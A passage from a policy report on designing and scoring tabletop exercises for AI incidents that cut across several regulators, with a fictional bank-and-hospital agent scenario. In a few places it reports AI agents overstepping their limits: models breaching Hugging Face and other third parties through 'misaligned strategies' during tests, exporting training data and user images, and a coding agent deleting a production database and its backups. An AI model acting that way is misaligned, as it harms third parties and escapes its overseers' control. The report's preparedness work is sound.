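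The understanding of what kind of incident it was also changed as more facts emerged. OpenAI at first treated the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the models had used "misaligned strategies", meaning methods their developer did not intend, to solve hard tasks (Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens*, 2026). Its wider review also found that agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services, and OpenAI removed user images that had ended up on hosting sites. A cybersecurity agency might expect to lead on the break-in, an AI regulator on the models' unintended methods, and a data protection authority on the data and images that ended up on outside services.

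Irregular's role resembles the shared supplier's in the chatbot example. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that the firm blamed the same fault in its test environment for the incidents at all three developers, and declined to say whether other clients had been affected. A regulator that heard from only one developer would have thought the mistake was isolated. The UK case is even more awkward because the AI Security Institute, a government body, was running the evaluation in which the model acted against outsiders. Planners would have to decide which authority investigates another part of government.

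Staffing could limit any of these inquiries. The Next Web reports that the EU unit responsible for the most advanced models had 36 people when its enforcement powers began on 2 August, days after the Hugging Face case became public. The incidents also support the finding from RAND Europe's exercises that governments depend on what developers choose to tell them. The Next Web notes that none of the monitoring in place had caught the wiki case.

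### Do exercises improve performance?

Case histories cannot show what would have happened without an exercise. Researchers have tried to find out by studying participants, mainly in health care, and their conclusions are cautious.

In 2004, Hsu and colleagues systematically reviewed studies of disaster training for hospital staff, most of which examined drills. They concluded that drills can help staff learn procedures and can expose problems in a plan, but that the evidence was limited and often lacked rigour. In 2017, Skryabina and colleagues mapped the research on health emergency exercises. Participants commonly reported more knowledge and confidence afterwards, and organisers found gaps in their plans. The studies usually measured outcomes through questionnaires and interviews, often completed soon after the exercise. Confidence is easy to measure at that point, but it may fade, and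 it does not ensure that officials will contact the right ministry.

The bombing of a Manchester concert in May 2017, which killed 22 people, shows that judgements about whether exercises helped can depend on what is measured. Skryabina and colleagues later surveyed and interviewed health staff who had responded, and found that those who had taken part in earlier exercises felt better prepared. The public inquiry examined whether the emergency services had worked together, and found that they had not. Fire crews took more than two hours to reach the scene. A large joint exercise a year earlier had exposed some of the same communication failures, which the police had not fixed. The exercises may have made individual nurses and paramedics readier without strengthening the links between organisations.

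For regulators, the links between authorities matter most, so the best outcome measure would be something an outsider can time or count, such as how long a supervisor takes to pass a warning to a data protection authority. The strongest practical design would measure this without notice, before an exercise and again a year later, and compare the change with that of similar authorities that had not taken part. Evaluations rarely do this. The Bank of England came close in 2018 when it timed the joint public statements and attributed their speed to earlier fixes, but it had no comparison group.

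### False assurance or failed follow-up?

Critics argue that exercises make governments feel prepared when they are not. Defenders reply that the exercises gave good warnings but governments ignored them. The cases partly support both sides.

| Crisis | Foreseen | Missed | Known but not repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, United States | Confusion over whether HHS or FEMA led | The change of lead; evacuation flights | Unclear roles and poor information sharing |
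| COVID-19, United Kingdom | A severe pandemic would overwhelm the system | The main plan's poor fit with a coronavirus | Cygnus's recommendations |
| Northern Rock, 2007 | The need for better ways to handle a failing bank | Unknown, because so little about the simulations is public | The law on failing banks |
| Credit Suisse, 2023 | The failure of a global bank | That ministers would prefer a takeover | State backing for emergency loans |
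| AI incidents, 2026 | Agents acting beyond control; dependence on developers for information | Tests as the source of harm; unreleased models | Too early to judge |

Nobody who read the reports on Cygnus or Crimson Contagion could have felt reassured, so the charge that exercises give false assurance is weakest for these two, where critics make it most often. In Britain, however, many of the people responsible never read a report. Ministers and councils who knew only that an exercise had taken place could easily have assumed that it had gone well.

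Exercises more plausibly give false assurance about what they leave out. If planners do not test supply chains, the after-action report will have no findings about them, and readers may assume that the supply chains are sound. Officials from five of the ten states that GAO interviewed felt underprepared for COVID-19 and said that exercises had seldom covered the problems they later faced, such as large-scale logistics. Officials from two states had never seen a scenario in which FEMA played as large a part as it did in the pandemic. GAO also heard that some localities had been reluctant to join biological exercises before 2020 because they thought the scenario would never happen.

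Defending exercises by blaming poor follow-up works well for Cygnus and Northern Rock, but less well for Crimson Contagion. Even if Congress had acted at once on HHS's findings and given HHS the money and power to direct other departments, the White House might still have moved the lead to FEMA in March 2020, leaving the new powers with the wrong department. Acting on an exercise's findings can fail if the exercise rested on a wrong assumption, so planners need to challenge their assumptions as well as follow up their recommendations. Better follow-up alone would not have settled the Swiss decision either, because the authorities had a workable plan and preferred something else.

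The Bank of England and its partners could speed up their joint public statements because the change required few resources, they could make it themselves, and another exercise would soon show whether it had worked. The world's clearing houses have rehearsed twice with incompatible file formats because no authority can impose a common one. A reorganisation left nobody responsible for GAO's recommendations. Disputes between AI regulators are likely to resemble the file-format problem, because resolving them will usually require changes by two authorities, and often by a legislature. An after-action report should assign each such change to one office with a lasting legal existence, and set a date for somebody outside that office to check it, because assigning it to "regulators" leaves nobody responsible.

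## Who should take part in an AI exercise, and on what legal terms?

The convener of an exercise usually chooses the players, approves the scenario and writes the after-action report, so it strongly influences which problems appear and who has to fix them. The findings may also favour the convener. For example, HHS recommended giving itself more power in its report on Crimson Contagion.

### Choosing a convener

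| Convener | What it can compel | Whom it can easily invite | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| National AI institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute | Usually nothing | Model developers, technical researchers | Towards dangerous model abilities, and towards staying on good terms with developers |
| Cyber agency, such as CISA | Very little | Infrastructure companies, security firms, foreign cyber agencies | Towards incidents that have an attacker |
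| Financial authority | Records, and usually attendance, from the firms it supervises | Banks, market infrastructures, foreign supervisors | Towards keeping financial services running |
| Emergency-management office, such as FEMA | Nothing from companies | Government departments, states, councils, emergency services | Towards effects on the ground, and away from the fault in the software |
| International body, such as the G7 | Nothing | Member governments and companies they suggest | Towards findings that every member can accept |
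| Research institute, such as RAND | Nothing | Anyone willing, including rivals and former officials | Towards dramatic scenarios, or its funders' interests |

Unlike an AI institute, the EU's AI Office is a regulator. It can demand access to a model and fine its developer, so it could probably persuade any developer to attend. But the developer might treat the invitation as the start of an investigation and send only its lawyers. A financial authority has the same problem with banks, since it can make a bank attend but can't make it speak openly.

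Developers are the hardest participants to secure. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, write that companies now decide how, when and what to report after their AI systems break out. A company with that much discretion can also decline to take part in an exercise. Governments could use their purchasing power, which officials discussed in RAND Europe's exercises, to require attendance in their contracts with AI suppliers.

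CISA has the most experience with large cyber exercises, but its capacity is in doubt. Michael Daniel, head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share intelligence about attacks, told Roll Call that the agency had been sending fewer alerts, which he attributed to lower staffing and funding (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

For the chatbot leak, the best convener is probably a cabinet office or similar coordinating body in government, working with a research institute. The cabinet office can invite every level of government, and it has little to gain from the outcome because it would not be giving orders to the bank or the supplier. The institute can write the scenario and run the day, but it should not be responsible for getting problems fixed afterwards, since it has no authority to press anyone to act. Each authority taking part should also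 have a planner on the design team who can add decisions to the scenario but cannot delete those proposed by other authorities. This would have met the complaint that Wales took part in Exercise Pegasus without organising it.

### Two earlier proposals

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes a permanent US office for AI emergencies, modelled on the federal office for pandemic preparedness. It would forecast dangerous capabilities, talk regularly to developers, write response plans and alert the president. Each plan would specify what triggers it and include flowcharts and contact details for AI companies and the firms that supply their computing power. Regular drills would test whether warnings reach the right people. Agencies would use tabletop exercises and written agreements to settle who does what.

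CISA did some of this work around the same time, through its two AI tabletops in 2024 and the playbook that followed. These dealt with cybersecurity, whereas Wasil and colleagues also wanted plans for models that escape human control or help people make biological weapons. They expected warnings to get stuck inside government. A junior official who heard about a dangerous model might not know whom to tell, or might tell a senior official who lacks the background to see why it matters.

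The proposal has two weaknesses as a plan for incidents that involve several regulators. First, the office would forecast, plan, coordinate and advise, but these tasks would not let it order other agencies to act, so it could end up in the position HHS was in during Crimson Contagion. Second, the three main scenarios are all threats to national security, so the office would tend to invite defence and intelligence officials first and might never meet the people who regulate banks or hospitals. A government that creates such an office should do so by statute, because GAO's recommendations on biodefence exercises were left with no one responsible for them when a new strategy abolished the steering committee.

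A year earlier, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) had discussed exercises between rival states. It came out of a workshop held by OpenAI's geopolitics team and a research lab at the University of California, Berkeley. Confidence-building measures are steps that rivals take to avoid misreading each other. During the Cold War, they included direct telephone lines and invitations to observe military exercises. For AI, the workshop's list included crisis hotlines, sharing information about incidents, and tabletop exercises. Such measures are usually voluntary, so governments can start small and drop what doesn't work.

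The United States and China announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents in September 2026. A joint tabletop would be a sensible next step, because it would show whether each side understands the other's messages as intended. Shoker and colleagues warn that states are reluctant to reveal what their technology can do, but a scenario about a fictional model would avoid much of this problem. The G7's planned exercises, which Colliander described in October, will not test communication between rivals, because all the members are allies or close partners.

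### Who needs a seat

An organisation should take part if its decisions could change what the others have to do. Controllers can play a missing organisation, but they tend to answer faster and more helpfully than the real one would.

| Seat | Main decision it brings | What players may assume if the seat is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Whether to change or withdraw the model for all customers | A fix will be ready by evening |
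| Company using the model | Whether to switch the system off and serve people another way | Switching off costs nothing |
| Cloud provider | Whether to cut off the computers running the model, and which records to keep | The records exist and are easy to read |
| Sector regulators | Whether a bank or hospital may go on using the system | Finance and health want the same thing |
| Data protection authority | Whether to ban the use of personal data | It will accept the financial supervisor's plan |
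| AI authority | Whether to restrict the model itself | It can act the same day |
| Cyber agency | Whom to warn, and in how much detail | A general warning is enough |
| Prosecutor | Whether to open a criminal case and secure evidence | Engineers may wipe and restore the system |
| State or regional government | Whether to use powers under its own laws | National officials can speak for it |
| Foreign counterpart | Whether to act against a supplier in its territory | It will reply within minutes |

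Companies that use AI may need to prepare before they take part. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, says that many organisations have rehearsed for ransomware and stolen data, but not many have updated their plans for AI incidents. Hengesbaugh gives no figure, and is a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, a firm that advises companies on such matters. Still, the organisers could ask each company a month in advance who would decide to switch the chatbot off. If nobody knows, it is better to find out then than to spend half the exercise on it.

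### The head, the lawyer and the duty officer

Each authority should send its head, a lawyer and a duty officer. The head can commit the authority to a position, such as giving up the lead role. The lawyer can say which law allows an order and whether the authority may pass on a company's report. The duty officer, who would take the first call at night, knows which phone numbers work and who should receive each form.

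Exercises that include only senior people miss problems among junior staff. These staff may not know who is in charge, as in the American response to COVID-19, or may have to retype messages from one computer system into another, as in the Crimson Contagion exercise. Lawyers matter because officials can easily promise action they have no power to take. Lawyers can also correct a company that misreads the rules, as some firms did in the Bank of England's 2024 cyber stress test.

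The chatbot exercise would have 12 seats, because both the bank and the hospital use the system, and each has its own regulator. With three people per seat, it would have 36 players, about twice as many as in each of RAND Europe's sessions. A small authority that cannot spare three people for a day could keep its lawyer at the office and available by telephone, which is also closer to how a real incident would work. Lawyers will be reluctant to give firm opinions on the spot, so the facilitator should accept provisional answers and have the lawyers confirm them in writing within, say, two weeks.

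### Why people hold back

Suppose a bank's head of security admits during the exercise that the bank never tested whether a customer could trick its chatbot. The financial supervisor is in the room, and nothing obliges it to disregard the admission. It might open an investigation the following week or ask about the missing test at the next inspection.

If an official writes down the admission, the note becomes a government record, which a journalist or a customer's lawyer could request under public-records law. American federal law exempts confidential business information and some internal discussions, but the bank would have to rely on an agency to apply those exemptions correctly, perhaps years later. If the bank's own lawyers had warned about the missing test, their advice would normally be privileged, so a court could not force the bank to disclose it. Repeating the advice in front of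 regulators could end that protection.

Other legal limits apply to what participants tell one another and what they agree to do. If two competing developers agree during the exercise to delay their next models until they have fixed a shared fault, they may be breaking competition law, even if the delay would help the public. A developer that explains how its safeguards work could lose a trade secret, because legal protection usually depends on reasonable efforts to keep the information secret. Classification rules prevent an intelligence official who knows that a foreign state was behind the leak from saying so in a room where most people have no security clearance.

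### Four protections and what they leave out

| Protection | What it does | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic Light Protocol | Labels information red, amber, green or clear to show how far recipients may pass it on | It has no legal force against a court order or a records request |
| Non-attribution | Stops participants from revealing who said something | They may still use what they heard |
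| Statutory protection for shared information | Limits lawsuits, disclosure and regulatory use | Only the kinds of information that the statute defines |
| Written limit on enforcement use | Commits regulators not to use statements from the exercise against the speaker | Courts, private claimants and authorities that did not sign |

Cybersecurity teams worldwide use the Traffic Light Protocol to label how widely information may be shared. Red information stays with the people who received it, amber stays within their organisations and sometimes their clients, green can go to the wider professional community, and clear can go to anyone. The labels would have helped at Cyber Storm IX, where industry centres received intelligence without knowing whether they could pass it on. They do not replace security classifications or give a player without clearance access to classified material.

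The Chatham House Rule, the best-known form of non-attribution, allows participants to use the information they receive but not to identify the speaker. It suits a seminar better than an exercise with regulators, because companies fear that regulators will use what they learn. The rule also offers little protection when only one developer attends, since outsiders can guess who explained the model.

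A written limit on enforcement deals with this fear more directly. Each regulator would sign a letter before the exercise promising not to use anything said there as evidence, or as a reason to open a case. In American aviation, a long-standing rule bars the FAA from penalising pilots on the basis of reports they send to a NASA-run safety programme, unless the reports concern accidents or crimes. A letter for an AI exercise would need similar exceptions, including one for immediate danger to life. It should also leave regulators free to act on anything they learn independently, because otherwise a company could protect itself from enforcement by disclosing everything at the exercise. Some authorities may not be able to sign, since an independent regulator with a duty to investigate serious breaches can't promise to ignore one.

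The organisers can avoid much of the difficulty by inventing the companies. The Nordic and Baltic authorities used fictional banks in 2024. A bank's staff would play a fictional bank, using a briefing that sets out what it has and has not tested, so that admitting that a test was missed reveals nothing about their employer. The authorities would still play themselves, because the exercise is about their powers. However, a fictional bank has no real contact list or supplier contract, so the exercise cannot test whether the companies' own lists and contracts work. Companies would have to check those privately.

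### The American information-sharing law

In the United States, the main statutory protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (text on govinfo), which seems to address most of the worries above. When a company gives the government a cyber threat indicator (roughly, technical information about an attack or a weakness) or a defensive measure, the government must keep it out of public-records disclosures. The company keeps any legal privilege or trade secret protection. Federal and state authorities may not use the information to regulate the company's lawful activities, including through enforcement. Companies can also exchange indicators without breaking competition law, and courts must dismiss lawsuits against private companies for sharing or receiving indicators in line with the Act (text on Justia).

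The law protects only indicators and defensive measures. The message that tricked the chatbot probably qualifies as an indicator, but the admission that the bank never tested for such messages may not. The law probably doesn't cover the hospital software that ranks patients wrongly after an update at all, since nobody attacked it. Most of what people say in an exercise is about roles, delays and doubts, which the law doesn't protect.

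Even where the Act applies, authorities may draw on indicators when they write cybersecurity rules, and prosecutors may use them in cases of fraud, identity theft, espionage or theft of trade secrets. The Department of Homeland Security's system for receiving indicators automatically passes them to several other departments, including Justice, so a bank that reports to CISA should assume that federal prosecutors can see the report. Companies that send indicators to the government electronically generally have to use this system to be protected from lawsuits, although a regulated company may instead write to its own federal regulator about a threat.

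The law's future is also uncertain. It originally ran until 30 September 2025, according to the text on govinfo. Congress has since renewed it only for short periods, through temporary funding bills, and has let it lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The current extension lasts until 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, so the law was still in force as of 5 December.

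Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the cyber threat-sharing law until 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A long extension has support in both parties. Roll Call reports that Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, has blocked it because he wants an amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Democrats won the Senate in November, so he will lose the chair in January, but the law expires before then.

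Daniel told Roll Call that information sharing had not changed much under the short renewals, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. He thought the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but wanted Congress to add terms for newer problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers.

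The dates matter to exercise planners because the Act protects only information that companies share before it expires. If it lapses on 11 December, an indicator sent on the 10th would stay protected, but one sent on the 14th would not be. Congress could cover the gap retroactively, as one Senate bill proposed for an earlier lapse, but a company's lawyers are unlikely to rely on that. The invitation should therefore include its own confidentiality terms, which would apply even if the Act had lapsed.

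### How much to publish

Secrecy encourages candour and hides technical weaknesses from attackers, which may help explain why the G7's financial authorities publish so little about their exercises. Companies are also more likely to return the following year if the exercise did not embarrass them.

The argument for publishing an exercise's findings is that people are then more likely to act on them. British councils could not act on lessons from Exercise Cygnus that the government kept from them, and even GAO could not obtain many of the reports on American biological exercises. Outsiders who don't know what problems an exercise revealed can't ask a minister why those problems remain. Publication matters most for disputes between authorities, which usually last for years and which neither side can resolve alone.

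A report with a public part and a restricted part could serve both purposes. The public part would list decisions that no authority could take, decisions that more than one authority claimed, laws that blocked information sharing, and fixes, each with an owner and a deadline. It would name the authorities but not the companies or individuals. The restricted part would contain technical weaknesses, each company's performance, and anything classified. Denmark's financial authorities divided their findings in a similar way in 2025. The public part could be published within the three months that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended.

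All participants should agree on how to divide the report into public and restricted parts before the exercise, when nobody knows who will look bad. The invitation should state who owns the report, who may release it, and that findings about legal powers will be public unless publication would endanger someone or expose a specific weakness to attackers. The organisers also need a legal basis for withholding the restricted part. In the United States, the 2015 Act would exempt only the indicators and defensive measures in that part, so they would have to rely on ordinary public-records exemptions for the rest.

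A split report takes more work to produce. If a lawyer for each of the 12 seats spends two days checking which findings belong in which part, that is 24 working days of legal time, not counting time spent settling disagreements. Splitting the report also makes officials somewhat less candid, because an official who knows that a dispute over who leads will be made public may avoid having it. That loss is probably worth accepting, because an exercise on divided authority achieves little if the authorities can keep their disputes private, and officials can still speak freely about everything that goes into the restricted part.

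Readers of the public part could not tell whether an authority had moved an awkward finding into the restricted one. A national audit office could read both parts and publish a short statement on whether the split followed the agreed rules. A year later, it could check whether the owners had finished their repairs. The auditor would need security clearance and the right to see company information, so the organisers should arrange both before sending any invitations.

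## How would an AI exercise across several regulators run and be scored?

The exercise below is an illustration with fictional companies. The powers it gives each authority are assumptions that lawyers would have to check. A cabinet office convenes the exercise, a research institute writes and runs it, and everyone has signed the confidentiality terms. It mainly tests whether seven authorities can give consistent orders about an AI system that none of them fully controls.

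### The incident

A developer in US state C sells a general-purpose AI agent that does office work. Banks use it to prepare payments, and hospitals use it to book and rank appointments, in EU countries A and B, the UK, and US states C and D. At 08:00 on a Monday (hour 0), the developer releases an update with a fault that mixes up customers' stored instructions. A bank in country A pays some bills twice, and a hospital in country B loses urgent referrals. Patients' records then appear in messages to bank customers. The players see these symptoms long before they learn the cause, which at first could be an attack, the update or a staff mistake.

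Most real failures of this kind are not attacks. *EU’s First DORA Review Finds One-Third of Financial ICT Incidents Spread* (Sikder, 2026) reports that supervisors counted 3,383 major IT incidents at EU financial firms in their first annual review. One-third crossed borders, and only 10% were cyber incidents. If the scenario opened with a hostile state, participants would rehearse the less common case, and the security agencies would be in charge from the start.

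The planners write down the true cause and sequence of events in what FEMA's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* calls a "ground truth" document, which holds the details that must stay consistent throughout. In this exercise, only the controllers see it.

### Who can decide what?

Before the exercise, the planners list the decisions that the incident will require and draw a grid with a row for each decision and a column for each authority. Each authority ticks entries in its own column, and its lawyer writes the relevant law beside each tick.

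| Decision | AI Office | Financial supervisor, A | Data protection authority, A | Health regulator, B | UK data protection regulator | Attorney general, C | Health department, D | Ticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the agent from the EU market | ✓ | | | | | | | 1 |
| Undo the update for all customers worldwide | | | | | | | | 0 |
| Make the bank in country A stop or continue using the agent | | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | 2 |
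| Make the hospital in country B stop or continue using it | | | | ✓ | | | | 1 |
| Have the agent's logs kept or deleted | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ | | 5 |
| Choose which customers the developer's engineers help first | | | | | | | | 0 |

Nine of the 42 squares have a tick. No authority can make the developer undo the update worldwide or decide whom its engineers help first, so these are jurisdictional gaps. Two authorities can give orders about the bank's use of the agent, and five can give orders about what happens to the logs, so these are jurisdictional overlaps. The two authorities form one pair that could disagree and the five form ten (5 × 4 ÷ 2), so the evaluators have 11 pairs to watch.

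Counting ticks along each row can miss conflicts between separate decisions. Only the AI Office can withdraw the agent from the EU market, and only country B's health regulator can tell the hospital whether to keep using it, so neither decision looks contested. But if the AI Office withdraws the agent while the health regulator tells the hospital to keep using it, the hospital cannot obey both orders. The planners should therefore also list every order that each company could receive.

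State D's health department has no ticks. It could act on hospitals in its own state, but it depends on authorities elsewhere for these six decisions. The planners should ask who, if anyone, would keep it informed.

A tick may also overstate what an authority can do. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists "Response capacity exists on paper only" among its main insights from a meeting on AI incidents. Because a power that takes months to use is no help in a scenario that lasts days, the authority should write beside each tick how many days the order would take and when it last issued one.

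### The timetable

The exercise takes one day and covers the first 102 hours of the incident. Each block runs in real time, and then the scenario clock jumps to the next block. Under FEMA's doctrine, planners record who sends each inject, who receives it, what the players should do and by when. For an exercise about authority, they also need to record which problem the inject tests and what evidence would reveal it.

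| Clock | Scenario hour | Inject | Problem tested | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:30 | 2 | The bank sees double payments and the hospital loses referrals; each hears only its own news | Information cannot pass | When a player first connects the two |
| 10:00 | 9 | The bank's first notice to its supervisor falls due | Mismatched deadlines | Time of the notice; which authorities have heard nothing |
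| 10:20 | 12 | Patients' records appear in messages to bank customers | Several claim the lead | Cards on which each authority privately names the lead |
| 11:10 | 20 | The AI Office prepares to withdraw the agent; country B's health regulator needs it kept running | Conflicting orders | Two written orders that the hospital cannot both obey |
| 11:50 | 30 | The hospital's early warning falls due | Mismatched deadlines | Time of the warning; whether it mentions the bank |
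| 13:15 | 40 | Country A's data protection authority wants the leaked records deleted from the logs; the financial supervisor and state C's attorney general want the logs intact | Conflicting orders | Orders to the bank and the developer, with the law cited |
| 14:00 | 54 | The developer traces the fault to its update but has only one repair team | No authority has the power | Who chooses where the team goes, and under what law |
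| 14:40 | 84 | The last of five more notices falls due | Mismatched deadlines | Notices sent; whether their accounts of the cause agree |
| 15:05 | 90 | Undoing the update would end the hospital delays but remove a security fix that the banks need | No authority has the power | An order that binds every customer, or the lack of one |
| 15:40 | 102 | The developer's report to the AI Office may be due | Mismatched thresholds | How each player classifies the harm |

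The organisations must send eight notices by hour 102. The bank must send three: a first notice to its financial supervisor by hour 9, a fuller one by hour 81 and a data protection report by hour 84. The hospital in country B must also send three, by hours 30, 78 and 84, and a UK hospital whose records leaked must send one by hour 84. The developer's deadline depends on how it classifies the harm. If the lost referrals are a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the EU code gives it two days from hour 54, until hour 102. If they are "other serious harm", it has 15 days, until hour 414. The planners decide in advance to score the developer against the two-day deadline.

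At hours 20 and 40, whoever plays the hospital, the bank or the developer should ask for every order in writing and reply, "We have received this instruction as well. Which should we follow?" If neither authority has issued an order after 20 minutes, the controllers send a reserve inject in which the hospital's director phones both authorities to ask whether to switch the agent off that night.

Because the scenario clock jumps, a notice scored as on time shows only that the company knew what to send and to whom. A functional exercise is needed to test whether its staff could have completed the form at three in the morning.

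The last injected problem ends at about 16:10, which leaves 50 minutes for discussion. Planners should protect that time if the morning overruns. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes reflection after an exercise as crucial but neglected, because most attention goes to planning and running the exercise.

### Five measures

The planners set a target for each measure before the exercise starts, so the convener cannot decide afterwards what counted as success. In FEMA's doctrine, a target has a task, a size and a time limit. Here, one target could be that all seven authorities name the same lead authority within 60 minutes of the inject at hour 12.

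- **Time to an agreed lead** runs from that inject until all the authorities write the same name on their cards and the authority they name accepts.
- **Notices on time** is the number sent by their deadlines divided by the number required.
- **Conflicting orders** counts pairs of orders that one organisation cannot both obey.
- **Decisions without a lawful owner** counts the decisions in the grid for which, by the end, no player has cited a law that gives them the power.
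- **Repairs completed** is the share finished and checked after six months, and again after 12.

Suppose a first group of players agrees on a lead after 18 minutes. The companies send six of the eight notices on time, or 75%. The hospital, the bank and the developer each receive one pair of conflicting orders, for a total of three pairs. Two decisions have no one with the legal authority to make them.

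A second group takes 50 minutes to agree on a lead, sends seven notices on time (88%), produces one pair of conflicting orders and finds two decisions without an owner. The first group scores nearly three times as well on speed because the financial supervisor speaks first and everyone else takes the incident for a payments problem. Nobody in that group asks the health regulator whether the hospital can manage without the agent. The second group spends half an hour establishing what the lead authority can order and whom it has to consult, which prevents two of the conflicts.

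Evaluators can check for hasty agreement by collecting the cards again at hours 40 and 102. If the names differ on the later cards, the players gave the same name at hour 12 without agreeing on an arrangement. Evaluators should also avoid adding the five measures into one total, because a good score for fast agreement could then offset a poor score for giving a hospital impossible instructions.

Both groups found the same two decisions that no one was responsible for, because the law doesn't assign them to anyone, and more practice would not have changed that. The developer might volunteer to undo the update, which would solve the problem on the day, but the evaluators should record this as "settled by consent" because another developer might refuse. Small differences in the other measures mean little, since each notice counts for 12.5 percentage points and a single lawyer's oversight could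 account for the difference.

Broader ratings of countries use criteria that are easier to meet. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses a country's capacity to respond to AI incidents partly by whether an emergency plan covers AI, whether agencies have explicit coordination arrangements and whether exercises with AI scenarios have taken place since 2024. These criteria are sensible for an outside assessment, but holding this exercise would meet the last one even if all the regulators' orders conflicted.

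### Counting repairs

Repairs that one authority can make alone need a separate score from joint repairs, which require two or more authorities or a change in the law. Suppose the after-action report lists 12 repairs, of which seven are single-authority repairs, such as correcting a contact list, and five are joint. After six months, six of the 12 are complete (50%), all of them single-authority repairs. After a year, eight are complete (67%), but only one of those is a joint repair (20% of the five). The overall figure looks respectable even though the disputes that prompted the exercise are mostly unresolved.

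American figures show how high a completion rate can be. GAO's *Emergency Preparedness* (2014) found that by November 2014, five federal departments had closed 98 of 104 repairs (94%) from a 2010 exercise on a nuclear attack and 73 of 75 (97%) from a 2011 exercise on an earthquake. They had closed only 63 of 102 (62%) from the response to Hurricane Sandy in October 2012. The departments had at least ten months less to make the Sandy repairs, and repairs after real disasters may also be harder. One of the few repairs still open from the 2010 exercise was to find a way for fire departments across the country to communicate with one another, which no single department could arrange.

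The departments supplied these figures themselves. They tracked repairs in separate systems, and FEMA could not make other departments update the shared one. A department can also close a repair just by carrying out the planned action, such as holding a workshop it promised. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general recommended validating completed repairs (DHS OIG (2012)). For this exercise, the simplest check is to give the original inject to different staff a year later. If the financial supervisor and the data protection authority have agreed how to handle logs, a new duty officer at each should be able to find the agreement and give the bank the same answer.

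Someone also has to track whether the problems an exercise reveals are fixed. In 2020 GAO found that FEMA had no formal way to track fixes and had completed after-action reviews for only 29% of the disasters from 2017 to 2019. FEMA's parent department has since introduced a system for resolving problems, according to Legis1's summary of a paper by Congress's research service. But the government still does not publish the results of its national exercises, so outsiders can't check whether the problems were fixed.

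The report need not delay the repairs. According to GAO, FEMA circulated its report on the 2010 exercise to other agencies for comment within 60 days. That exercise was far larger than this one, so a public report within three months is realistic.

### Harder versions

In the month before the exercise, a controller telephones each authority's duty officer without notice at a random hour, says the call is a test, and asks the officer to pass a short message to one of the other six authorities. The seven authorities form 21 pairs (7 × 6 ÷ 2), and the controller can test each pair with one call. The score is the share of messages that arrive within 30 minutes. A low score would cast doubt on whether the authorities could agree as quickly in a real incident as they do in the exercise, where everyone is in the same room.

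The grid helps planners choose which authority to leave out of a second run. Without the AI Office, nobody can withdraw the agent from the EU market, and the number of gaps rises from two to three. That run tests whether the other players notice the new gap or assume that the office would act. Without country A's data protection authority, there are still two gaps, but the pairs that could disagree fall from 11 to six. The exercise would look smoother because the authority most likely to object was absent.

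The exercise would be very different if the agent were open-weight, like the second model that Shamir and colleagues describe. The AI Office could still ban sales, but hospitals would already have copies on their own computers. Nobody could undo the update for everyone, whatever the law allowed, so the evaluators would need to distinguish decisions that nobody has the legal power to take from decisions that are technically impossible to carry out. The regulators of banks and hospitals would matter more, because they can still instruct the organisations that use the model. The grid would also need to include the decision about who warns users the developer doesn't know about.

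Organisers who want decisions at a realistic pace could spread the ten injects over three days with rest days between them, as the Nordic and Baltic authorities did.

### Finding scenarios systematically

Planners tend to write scenarios about failures they can already imagine. Safety engineers use a more methodical approach, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats an accident as a failure of control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies it to AI. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent, map who controls whom, list the orders that could be unsafe, and work out how each could come about. Either the controller gives a bad order, or a good order does not arrive or nobody carries it out.

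An order can be unsafe in four ways. For example, the regulator might never order the hospital to stop using the agent, might do so when staff have no other record of who is waiting, might do so too late, or might lift the order before the developer has fixed the fault. Checking each of the six decisions in the grid for these four problems gives planners 24 possible injects, from which they can pick the most dangerous.

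*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) warns that timing and duration are especially difficult because an AI system can act much faster than the people controlling it. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in nine seconds, according to the newsletter AI Pulse Daily Brief. No regulator could have intervened in that time, so for failures this fast, players should discuss limits agreed in advance, such as the largest payment an agent can make without a person's approval.

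The map of who controls whom depends on who draws it. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026), eight people from a Dutch city's staff, civil society groups and ombudsmen's offices mapped a tool that helps caseworkers decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. Their contributions revealed hazards that the city's public register of algorithms did not, including people's inability to contest a wrong decision. The group was small and included neither the tool's developers nor benefit claimants. Still, inviting an ombudsman for patients to one planning meeting would take little effort and might add an inject about a patient who cannot find out why the hospital cancelled an operation.

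### Can language models write injects or play absent authorities?

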